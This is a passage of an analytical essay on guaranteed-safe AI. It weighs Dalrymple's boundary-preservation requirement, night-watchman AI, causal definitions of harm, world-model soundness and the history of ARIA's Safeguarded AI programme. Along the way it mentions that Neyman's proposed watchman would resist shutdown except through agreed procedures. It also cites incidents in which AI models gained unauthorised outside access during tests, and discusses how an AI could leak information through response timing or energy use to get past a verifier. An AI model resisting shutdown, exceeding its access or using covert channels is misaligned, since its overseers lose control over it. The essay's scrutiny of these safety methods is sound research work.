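Suppose a man walks into the hospital with a gun. A prohibition on the AI's own violations would stop the AI from tackling him and wouldn't count anything he did to the patients. Leventov's example is killing Hitler in 1940, which he thinks most people and countries would have considered ethical. Lakin replied that the theory might need a rule such as "minimize net boundary violations". He disliked this because it comes close to utilitarianism, which would allow some violations whenever they prevent more.

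Dalrymple's answer is a "night watchman" AI, a term taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a 2023 post by Lakin that Dalrymple endorsed, collects his statements about it. After the acute risk period, a single dominant AI would guarantee everyone a baseline of security and do nothing more. Other people could then have their own AIs, because the watchman would keep them from going to war. Dalrymple acknowledged that a failure of the watchman would be disastrous. In February 2023 he wrote that it must be able to make credible threats of force, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors".

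An AI watchman's duty to prevent violations conflicts with a pure prohibition, which an AI can satisfy by doing nothing. Philosophers call a version of this conflict the paradox of deontology, which asks whether someone may kill one person to prevent five other killings. As D'Alessandro explains, the most popular answer is that each agent is responsible for not doing wrong itself. That answer doesn't suit a watchman, whose job is to reduce violations by everyone.

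The watchman can defend aggressors as well as victims if it can take the gun away. If it can only shoot the gunman or let him shoot a patient, Dalrymple's minimum over all citizens gives no guidance, because someone dies either way. The minimum is also the same whether the watchman kills a dictator or lets him kill millions.

Credible threats are also awkward to verify. A threat is just speech, but it is credible only if the policy includes using force when someone ignores it. A verifier could accept such a policy if people were very unlikely to ignore the threat. But under Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, it has to allow for the possibility that someone always ignores the threat, in which case the policy fails.

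Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) develops a similar idea in more detail. Neyman arrived at it independently and later learned that Drexler and Dalrymple had had a similar idea in 2022. His watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring people.

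That better respects the boundaries around people, but it gives Neyman's watchman more to do. To keep the peace, the watchman would also monitor the world closely enough to catch bioterrorists, and would prevent or audit rival superintelligences. It would resist attempts to shut it down except through procedures agreed in advance. Neyman also wants it to stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early and from using extortion in negotiations. Close surveillance is itself a problem for a boundary requirement, because Critch's definition also measures information that leaks out of a person.

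Commenters on the post doubted that anyone could write the rules. One asked whether squatting counts as initiating violence, and what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Another thought it would be even harder to separate legitimate influence from propaganda. A third warned that a worldwide monopoly on force would be alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Neyman expects the major powers to negotiate compromises, perhaps including an exemption for Taiwan, and suggests something like a court to settle unclear cases. He also assumes developers already know how to build AIs they can trust, so his proposal is a possible use for aligned AI and offers little help to someone who needs a formula for a verifier.

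Some threats can be handled more gently by making people's boundaries stronger. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* recommends using technology to do this. Dalrymple's masks are a good example, because a mask can keep out a virus without anyone having to overpower the person who released it.

### A filter or a motive

D'Alessandro argues that AI systems aligned with standard forms of deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, could endanger humanity. His argument doesn't directly challenge the boundary-preservation requirement, even though it also consists of prohibitions, because he counts an AI as morally aligned only if moral rules guide its behaviour to a large degree. In Dalrymple's design, the verifier applies the rules, and the system that produces the plans doesn't have to be guided by them.

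This matters because many of the dangers he describes, such as the AI that disables everyone to prevent births, come from an AI acting on its principles, and a filter gives an AI no principles to act on. The objection is much stronger against a night watchman that tries to minimise violations, because its motive is to meet the requirement.

Another of his arguments does apply to a filter. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill observe that everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which people come to exist. Those people will suffer and cause harm. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits count for much less than harms, the safest course is to do almost nothing. A verifier that counted every later violation that wouldn't have happened without the plan would reject nearly every plan for much the same reason, whatever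 the AI's motives.

D'Alessandro favours a reply by the philosopher Unruh, who holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the action doesn't increase anyone's risk, as judged beforehand. A verifier could apply this by comparing each person's risk with and without the plan. This test would solve the earlier problem of traffic deaths. But like a comparison of death rates, it would let an AI kill one person to save another, as long as a fair lottery chose the victim and nobody's overall risk went up. The requirement would still need a separate limit on violations the AI commits directly.

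Boundary preservation is probably closest to libertarian deontology, which centres on people's ownership of themselves and their right not to be interfered with. D'Alessandro thinks this theory may avoid some of the dangers of others, but he lists familiar problems with it, including monopolists who take all of a vital resource, companies that price people out of medicines they need, and hobbyists who build deadly viruses in their garages. The monopolist and the drug company closely resemble the food and cure cases. The hobbyist doesn't violate anyone's boundary until the virus gets out, so a watchman would have to enter the garage before there was any violation to stop.

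### Does every definition fail?

One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suspects that no reasonably precise definition of a boundary can be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. For any definition, the commenter expects that critics could easily describe ways to torture or destroy someone without violating it, or else show that it is unworkable. If someone tried to cover everything by claiming the whole US state they live in as their boundary, people would cross it constantly and millions of boundaries would overlap. The boundary alone could not separate acceptable crossings from unacceptable ones, which would require some idea of implied consent.

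Another reader objected that this claim covers all possible definitions but has no proof. The objection seems fair, because the examples show only that particular definitions fail, and a better one might succeed.

A later comment in the discussion makes a similar conjecture, that preserving a randomly chosen property of the boundary will probably either let an adversary damage the inside or constrain the person so much that the constraint itself does damage. The random choice favours simple properties, and the chosen property doesn't refer to what is inside. "Damage" here means moving towards a state that the person would like less. But even a proof would show only that most such properties fail. Programmers can write programs that sort a list, even though most random strings of code don't. The commenter concludes only that people need to do better than picking at random.

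A narrower version of the dilemma can be proved. Suppose a requirement protects a woman by looking only at her inner state and her boundary. Take two histories in which both of these are the same, but in one her brother is in a foreign prison and she never hears about it. The requirement is either met in both histories or violated in both, so if his imprisonment harms her, the requirement doesn't cover that harm. Extending her boundary to everything she cares about doesn't work for everyone at once, because her sister may care just as much about the same family house and want the opposite done with it.

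This rules out a boundary requirement that protects everything people care about, but Dalrymple never promised one. He needs only a short list that makes existential safety very likely. The brother also has a boundary of his own. A handful of counterexamples can't refute Dalrymple's hope, because critics would have to show that every short list leaves a likely route to catastrophe. Proponents would have to support it by writing the list, including the clauses on food, manipulation and consent.

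## The case for proving narrower or different requirements

Someone could accept most of the objections to boundary preservation and still want AI systems to come with proofs. On this view, researchers should begin with requirements they already know how to write, or define harm in some other way. The paper that named guaranteed-safe AI, by Dalrymple and colleagues, fits this view surprisingly well. It never proposes a boundary requirement, although Dalrymple had been promoting the idea for more than a year. The word "boundary" appears only in a footnote about the "boundary conditions" of physical models.

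### Eight levels of specification

The table lists all eight levels on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications, with an example of each for the hospital.

| Level | Kind of specification | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The system simply runs |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition and preference | Doctors watch it and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Don't harm the patients" |
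| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a limited property | A maximum hourly dose of a sedative |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks link human concepts to physical states | "No surgery without consent", with a network that recognises consent |
| 5 | Formulas that AI systems assemble from parts people have audited | Hundreds of AI-drafted clauses on drugs and equipment, all checked by doctors |
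| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for a comprehensive property | No violation of anyone's boundary |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | Everything patients, staff and everyone else might want |

A boundary requirement naturally belongs at level 6, but in practice it could easily end up lower. If a neural network decides which variables belong to the patient, the requirement is at level 4. If AI systems draft the clauses and people audit them, it is at level 5, which is probably closer to what Dalrymple has in mind. A rule that protects one patient's skin during one operation is only at level 3.

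The scale mixes how people write a requirement with how much it covers. It also leaves out the chance of success, which matters because a finished level 3 requirement protects more people than a level 6 requirement that nobody manages to write.

The closest thing to a boundary in the paper is a "conservative" requirement, one that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. For example, it might require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. This puts the barrier around the AI instead of around each person, which avoids having to define a person, but a system that met the requirement would be of little use to a hospital.

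Dalrymple and colleagues also consider learning the requirement from human behaviour. But many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data, and people usually can't read the learned requirement. Another option is to treat the AI and a human as partners in a game, with a shared goal that only the human knows. The AI has to keep learning from the human, and a verifier would check that the AI benefits the human. This still needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and boundaries were meant to remove that need.

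### Requirements for a single task

Engineers already write formal requirements for controllers, and avoiding collisions is a standard example. For a self-driving car, the formula can have the same form as the boundary requirement:

P≤δ [ F≤T ( dᵢ < m for some road user i ) ]

Here dᵢ is the distance between the car and road user i, and m is the smallest distance allowed. The world model has to predict where people will be, which is already hard, but it doesn't have to model anything inside them.

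The requirement can also apply to the whole car even when nobody can specify its parts. For example, we have a good formula for whether the car hits somebody, even though we have none for which camera images contain a pedestrian.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the full specification is a rulebook, a set of formal rules ranked by priority. The ranking can settle conflicts, such as whether the car may cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup controller takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules, since switching off a moving car would be dangerous.

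The other examples are less precise. The household robot must ensure that "no harm comes to humans", which brings back the original problem. The medical agent's specification requires it to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, but includes nothing about consent.

Some narrow requirements apply to hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places, stop after a set time or shut down on a remote command, and sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Such devices could help contain a dangerous AI without any formula for what it must not do to people.

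The best reason to start with tasks like these is that people can learn from mistakes, which they couldn't do after an extinction. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers can similarly fix a gap in a collision rule after an accident.

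A narrow rule is often a stand-in for what people really want, and a strong optimiser can satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose, an instance of Goodhart's law. A car might keep its distance from everyone outside by braking so hard that it injures its passengers. Narrow rules also don't add up to general safety, because proofs about cars, power grids and DNA synthesisers would offer no protection against an AI that did its damage through something else. They therefore suit systems with a limited job, but not the kind of system Dalrymple described in 2022, whose job was to protect the world.

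### Harm as a causal concept

A requirement could also cover all kinds of harm directly. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses a default utility and comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). An event harms someone if it leaves them below the default and caused this outcome instead of a better one. The harm is "strict" if the alternative to the event also would not actually have left them worse off. To test for causation, the modeller changes the event and may hold some other facts at their actual values.

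Their main example is a self-driving car that comes up behind a stationary car on a motorway. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car therefore steers into the safety fence, which injures him. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 for no injury and 0 for the worse crash that would have happened if the car had done nothing.

Suppose the default is that Bob is not injured. To test whether steering into the fence caused his injury, the modeller imagines that the car did not steer but still never hit the stationary car. Bob would then be unhurt, so the car harmed him. But if the car had not steered, he would actually have hit the stationary car, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

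Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the modeller adds alerting Bob as an option, and Bob could in fact have swerved, the harm becomes strict. The definition shows that they disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle who is right.

Whether an act counts as a harm also depends on the default. A waiter in the United States normally gets a tip, so Beckers and colleagues count withholding it as a harm there, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Their *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines the size of a harm as the utility of the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the utility of what happened. By this measure, Bob's harm is 0.5.

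In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson offer a rival definition that compares the outcome with what would have happened under a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor's default action is to prescribe the recommended drug, giving it to a patient who turns out to have a rare and severe allergy does not count as harm under this definition. Richens and his co-authors reply that in simple cases strict harm is essentially their own measure, taken over every possible default action and with a cut-off added. Both definitions therefore still require someone to choose a baseline.

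The utilities are the larger problem for a verifier. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utilities, so to check a requirement that covered everyone, the verifier would need to know how good every outcome is for every person. Boundaries were largely supposed to avoid the need for this information. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little because their models will have few variables, which is reasonable for a model of one car crash but not for a model of a whole city.

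### Poisoning a water supply

Harm and boundary violation are easiest to tell apart in a case that involves both. Suppose an AI runs a town's waterworks. The table compares the causal definition of harm with Dalrymple's test for a boundary violation. Under that test, the AI violates a boundary if its action makes a model of a typical person predict less accurately than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

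| What the AI does | Harm? | Boundary violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a lethal poison | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the poison just before a saboteur would have | Yes | Probably not |
| Secretly adds a drug that makes people calmer and healthier | No, unless they mind being drugged | Yes |
| Shuts off the water | Yes, if running water is the default | Probably not |
| Lets someone else poison the water | Yes, if people can expect the AI to stop it | No |

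The definitions agree on the plain poisoning case. Like a virus in a cell, the poison enters by a normal route but makes the model of a typical person fail badly.

Dalrymple's test has trouble when a saboteur is waiting, because people would have died anyway and the model would have failed just as badly. Critch's infiltration could still register the poison, since it doesn't subtract what would have happened otherwise. The harm definition also handles this case. The modeller holds fixed the fact that the saboteur's poison killed nobody, so people would have lived if the AI had added nothing. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

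The secret drug is the best example in favour of a boundary requirement. An AI aiming for a peaceful town could secretly medicate everybody, and a harm definition would allow this if the utilities measured only health and mood. The modellers could lower the utility of being drugged without consent, but they would have to think of that in advance, whereas a boundary requirement forbids it by default. The boundary requirement is weaker on the water shut-off. Thirst doesn't bypass anyone's senses, so the requirement needs its extra clause about clean water.

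A narrow rule could do better than either. It would allow only listed chemicals in the water, at permitted concentrations, and require the pressure to stay above a minimum. This would forbid the AI from poisoning the water (with or without a saboteur), secretly drugging it, or shutting it off, and the rule doesn't mention people. If the limits apply to whatever leaves the waterworks, the AI also has to catch poison that someone else added upstream. The rule works because a waterworks can affect people in only a few ways, which engineers can list. Nobody could write such a list for an AI with internet access.

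### Bounding the risk when the true model is unknown

All of these requirements assume a world model that people trust. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what can be guaranteed when nobody knows which model is true. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. Following the majority is unsafe because the correct member may be outvoted. It is safe to follow whoever predicts the most harm, but then even the least plausible theory could decide the outcome.

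Their solution weights each theory by its plausibility. Each theory has a probability of being true given the data so far, and predicts some probability of harm from a proposed action. The verifier multiplies these two probabilities for each theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm prediction as the bound. If the bound is too high, the system rejects the action.

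Suppose the waterworks AI wants to mix two treatment chemicals for the first time, and there are three theories about what will happen.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Mild reaction | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.0145 |
| Toxic reaction | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The mild theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.05, somewhat more cautious than the weighted average of about 0.03. If the toxic theory had a probability of 0.02 and the mild one 0.28, the toxic theory would have the largest product and the bound would rise to 0.90.

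The proof assumes that the true theory is also the most probable one. The chosen theory is then no more probable than the true one, but its probability times its predicted harm is at least as large. Its predicted harm must therefore be at least as large too, so it is a valid upper bound on the harm the true theory predicts.

But if the toxic theory in the table were true, the bound of 0.05 would be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true theory almost surely becomes and remains the most probable, provided it was among a countable set of candidates and started with a nonzero probability. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so the verifier can't tell whether it has enough. An AI's actions also affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues analyse that case too, but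 the bound then holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally loosens the bound.

In this method, harm can be any yes-or-no event, including "somebody's violation measure exceeds θ", so the method could be combined with a boundary requirement. It replaces the single agreed world model but doesn't settle what to forbid. Developers wouldn't have to write a definition of harm, but they would need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They mention that a language model might supply this data, "perhaps unreliably". An agent could then look for situations in which harm occurs but the system records none, much as it could look for gaps in a definition of boundaries.

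### What the Safeguarded AI programme funded

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA had £59 million, and the plan divided it among theory, software tools, machine learning and applications.

ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million in its first call for theory projects. ARIA lists 22 funded theory teams, most of them working on languages for world models and specifications or on methods of proof. By August 2026, it listed seven of them as closed. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, £14.2 million was planned for the toolkit's infrastructure and interfaces. ARIA also funded six teams to study social questions, including how to make AI follow the law and how to combine different people's safety preferences.

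In its August 2024 call, ARIA offered £5.4 million for the first phase of work on real-world applications, in which teams would draft models and specifications by hand. It wanted problems that were "known in principle", meaning complicated but requiring no new science, and that already had a working method to compare against. A boundary requirement would probably not have qualified, because there is no agreed definition of a boundary. ARIA also excluded verified software, reasoning that people already considered it possible and valuable.

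The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams took part. Of the two Oxford projects, one uses PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, to test AI systems that run business processes against safety benchmarks. The other is developing safety specifications for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. The announcement gives no formulas for these aims. ARIA says another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. These problems are at or near level 3.

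### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The machine-learning part was to give £18 million to a single non-profit. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI development would soon provide much of what the money was meant to buy. He told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they stopped it. The £18 million went to the toolkit instead.

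In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have put about £8 million into physical systems such as power grids. Existing projects could finish. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

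Ammann's thesis of May 2026 also gives a political reason. The programme was originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Verified software, which the 2024 call had set aside as too familiar, is now the main application. In its call for these projects, ARIA (2026) describes the goal as proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification". The programme is due to end in late 2027.

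There is no sign that any funded project tried to formalise boundaries. None of the 22 theory projects or six social ones mentions them in its title. Ammann's thesis uses the word only for the limits of organisations and for the line between hardware and software. Its example specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and it leaves "harmful" undefined. Teams may have worked on things their titles don't mention, and one theory project, on models that connect several scales, could help with recognising the same boundary at different levels of detail. But ARIA never asked anyone to deliver a boundary requirement, so the programme's change of direction is no evidence that one would have failed.

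## Whether the world model can be accurate enough

Engineers can describe a waterworks accurately enough to prove some of its properties. A boundary requirement also needs a description of people, and a proof that a plan meets the requirement holds only within that description. Much of the dispute about guaranteed-safe AI is over whether anyone can write such a description accurately enough.

### Six levels of world model

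Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. The table adds an example of each level for the hospital.

| Level | Kind of world model | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | Developers train the system on past cases and hope new ones are similar |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | A neural network predicts how patients will do, and nobody can read its reasoning |
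| 2 | An AI that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established scientific models seriously | The AI proposes several accounts of how a sedative works, and doctors check that it gives the textbook one enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Pharmacologists and nurses have approved every arrow |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | A proof connects the sedative model to the underlying chemistry |
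| 5 | None, because the requirement has to hold in every possible world | The software never prescribes more than a fixed dose, whatever happens outside it |

A system can use different levels for different parts of its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for the system's sensors but don't expect the same rigour for social phenomena. A boundary requirement would probably need at least level 3 for the part that describes people, because at lower levels nobody has checked which influences on a person the model includes. Language models could draft much of the model as readable programs, though Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be a main challenge.

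### What makes a simplification sound

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that never rules out anything that can really happen. If we let the real world move forward one step and then translate the result into the model's terms, that result must be among the outcomes we would get by translating the starting state first and then running the model one step. Dalrymple and colleagues write this as f∘a ⪯ a∘g, where f is the real dynamics, g is the simplified dynamics, a is the translation, and ⪯ means roughly "is contained in". The composition reads from left to right.

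Suppose a sedated patient's body removes between 20 and 50 percent of the drug each hour, depending on her liver. The simplified model records only whether the level in her blood is low, medium or high.

| Level now (mg per litre) | Real level an hour later | What the model must allow |
|---|---|---|
| High (4 to 8) | 2 to 6.4 | Medium or high |
| Medium (2 to 4) | 1 to 3.2 | Low or medium |
| Low (below 2) | Below 1.6 | Low |

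A model that allowed only "medium" after "high" would be unsound, because a patient with a slow liver can go from 7 to 5.6, which is still "high". But the sound version also allows her to stay at "high" forever, although her drug level always falls below 4 within four hours. A verifier could use the sound version to prove that her level won't move up a category without another dose, but not to prove that she will wake up.

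Nora Ammann and colleagues rely on this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). They argue that a model's claims have to be true but don't have to be exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee even if the exact temperature is unknown. They also cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber hitting the ball was the hardest part to simulate, but modeling it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that a sound one is feasible, because the springs came with no certified limit on their error.

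The theory teams in Dalrymple's programme were meant to write a dissertation-length document defining languages for sound models of many kinds of systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, doubts that such models can be both sound and informative. A model in which anything can happen at any moment is sound, but no useful plan would pass verification against it. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the hope of doing better "risible".

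### Mars landers, viruses and brains

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineer has ever had a proof of how a machine will behave in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out design errors in its landing software, but a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

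Dickson thinks biology is much harder. He claims that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting point. In 2024, Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. One of the researchers told a journalist that a map of the entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts cautiously from data, but Dickson complains that they discuss the problem only in a footnote.

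Ammann and colleagues reply that Dickson demands precision where a bound would be enough. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, a verifier could check each protein the virus codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This check needs a model of a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies.

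That is a good answer for viruses that enter cells this way. But Dickson also mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells by gene editing, and the test would miss this. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, would avoid the biology by letting DNA synthesisers make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof would then show only that the machine makes no unapproved sequences.

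Omohundro also argues, in a comment on Dickson's essay, that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary experience. This would help with level 4 only if modellers could derive facts about patients from those laws. Another commenter thinks they usually can't, and says that someone who had learned quantum field theory but never seen ice would have no idea how water freezes under pressure. A third commenter defends the chain of approximations that links physics to chemistry, but probably agrees that the gap is a serious problem for formal verification.

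### Unknown flaws in other people's computers

Even software, which should be the easiest case because its rules are exact, may be hard to model accurately enough. One reader of Dalrymple's plan asked about a very modest requirement, that a screen must always show which program a computer is running. An AI could defeat it with a zero-day, a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. The reader asked whether the world model would have to list every zero-day, or whether every computer would need verified hardware and software. Dalrymple believed his project would be one of humanity's largest scientific efforts but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. That estimate looks doubtful if verified computers turn out to be much more expensive than ordinary ones. Another sceptic, who had discussed the plan with him, found it very implausible and doubted that it could produce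 even a provably safe robot factory.

A commenter on Dickson's essay explains why the zero-day problem is hard. A programmer can prove that a program will behave as intended whatever input it receives, but this doesn't prove that the program won't harm other systems. It might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the proof would also have to cover the server's code, which the programmer has never seen.

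A boundary requirement has the same difficulty because it protects people from the system. Nobody has a complete description of how the patient works, as source code provides for software, and she may have vulnerabilities of her own. For example, flashing images that are harmless to most viewers can give some people seizures.

A conservative model can do without a list of flaws by assuming that an unverified computer might do anything once it receives an unusual input. A plan then passes only if it avoids such inputs or stays safe whatever the computer does. This could work for a controller with a few fixed connections, but an AI's plans would fail if they involved emailing strangers. Omohundro proposes replacing today's infrastructure with systems designed to be verified, and he concedes that the transition may involve great hardship and loss of life. His proposal doesn't help when the model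 must include people, such as patients, because they can't be redesigned to be verifiable.

### Caution, assumptions and failed proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable and highly accurate model of a human being would itself be an artificial general intelligence, so they propose representing each person by a set of possible behaviours.

They also argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough for a good world model. But an attacker needs to predict only the route it intends to use, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route an attacker could use. People may also be unable to read the AI's own model.

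Their most general reply is that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because outsiders can challenge a written assumption, but writing it down doesn't make it true. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the framework only moves the problem, since developers now have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out specific threats.

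Dalrymple expects people to notice a failure before deployment. That is reasonable when the model is too cautious, because they won't find a proof. But when the model leaves out a danger, proofs become easier to find, and there may be no warning.

Ammann and colleagues would therefore keep checking the model after deployment, with a backup controller ready as in the self-driving car. In one version, the verifier has to show only that, for about the next two steps, the main controller won't take the system into a state the backup can't recover it from. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is. The weakness is that both controllers rely on the same model. If it doesn't record that a chemical is poisonous, the verifier will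 wrongly conclude that the backup can still save the patient.

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship, but he calls the programme "vaporware" and wants to see a demonstration. One commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects to test the ideas. The lack of a toy version is harder to defend. One of the people who explained Dalrymple's plan in 2023 later said their main concern was the lack of prototypes. They had hoped for something like a Super Mario game with Knightian uncertainty, which would have been far simpler than a hospital.

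### How small errors add up

The 2024 paper's bound on model error leaves an assurance of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ after n steps, so keeping that assurance high over long periods requires a very small ε. A year contains 31,536,000 one-second steps.

| Chance of error per second, ε | Assurance over a day | Over a year | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 91.7% | Practically none | Practically none |
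| One in 10 million | 99.1% | 4.3% | Practically none |
| One in 100 million | 99.9% | 73% | Less than 0.01% |
| One in a billion | 99.99% | 96.9% | 39% |
| One in 10 billion | 99.999% | 99.7% | 91% |

An error rate of one in a million per second means an error about every twelve days. One in a billion means an error about every 32 years, which is still too often for a policy that is supposed to run for decades. These intervals are lower bounds on the time between errors that affect safety, since many errors in a model would make no difference to anyone's safety.

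ε is also hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a billion per second, observers would need about 3 billion seconds, or roughly 95 years, without an error. They could instead watch 95 similar hospitals for a year. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before, so an error rate measured before it arrives may understate the rate afterwards. The search for a good policy makes this worse because it favours plans that score well in the model, including those that do so only because the model is wrong.

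Some assumptions are false from the start. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August at the earliest.

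Nobody had offered a formal guarantee for these tests. If someone had assumed the tests were isolated and proved from this that the models couldn't affect outside systems, the guarantee would have been void from the start, however small its stated ε, because the assumption was false. Writing the assumption down might still have helped, since an engineer could have checked it by trying to reach an outside address.

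Dickson raises a similar problem with hardware. A proof may describe a machine perfectly, but users still have to know that the machine in front of them is the one described, with no manufacturing defects or secret back doors. Ammann and colleagues would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, and hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. That would make a swapped machine easier to detect, but someone would still have to check that the machine was connected to the right things.

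### Every route into a person

A boundary requirement needs a model of everything that can get into a person, which a rule against collisions does not. If the hospital model has 200 variables for the surroundings and 50 for the inside of one patient, there are 10,000 possible direct influences on her. For each one, the modellers have to include an arrow or claim that no such influence exists. The 10,000 don't include routes through anything the modellers didn't think of.

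People have missed such routes before. In the early twentieth century, factory workers painted watch dials with radium paint for years before doctors established that the radium was destroying their bones. A world model from that time would have had no arrow from the paint to the bone, so a verifier using it would have found no boundary violation.

Treating people as sets of possible behaviours doesn't solve this. The modellers no longer have to predict whether the patient will panic at the sight of a needle, but they still have to decide whether the set includes direct brain responses to, say, the hum of a machine in the next room. If it does, the verifier must reject any plan that uses the machine. If it doesn't, the modellers have assumed that the hum can't affect the brain directly, which is what they needed to find out.

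The mind is probably harder to model than the body. One commenter on Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Another commenter worked out an answer from the reply itself. Like Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues want the AI to solve only problems with one correct solution. The AI can then only give the solution or decline, so each use lets it choose at most one bit of what people see. If people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than N bits, they are safe as long as they use the system fewer than N times.

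A verifier could at least apply this rule, but the commenter lists several problems with it. Nobody knows a safe value for N, and it would have to depend on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. The AI could also send extra information through its response times or energy use. Drugs and diseases can alter someone's mind without conveying any information, so they would need separate proofs. The rule would also be very restrictive for the hospital's chatbot. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a chatbot that chose its own words would use up 1,000 bits in a few paragraphs.

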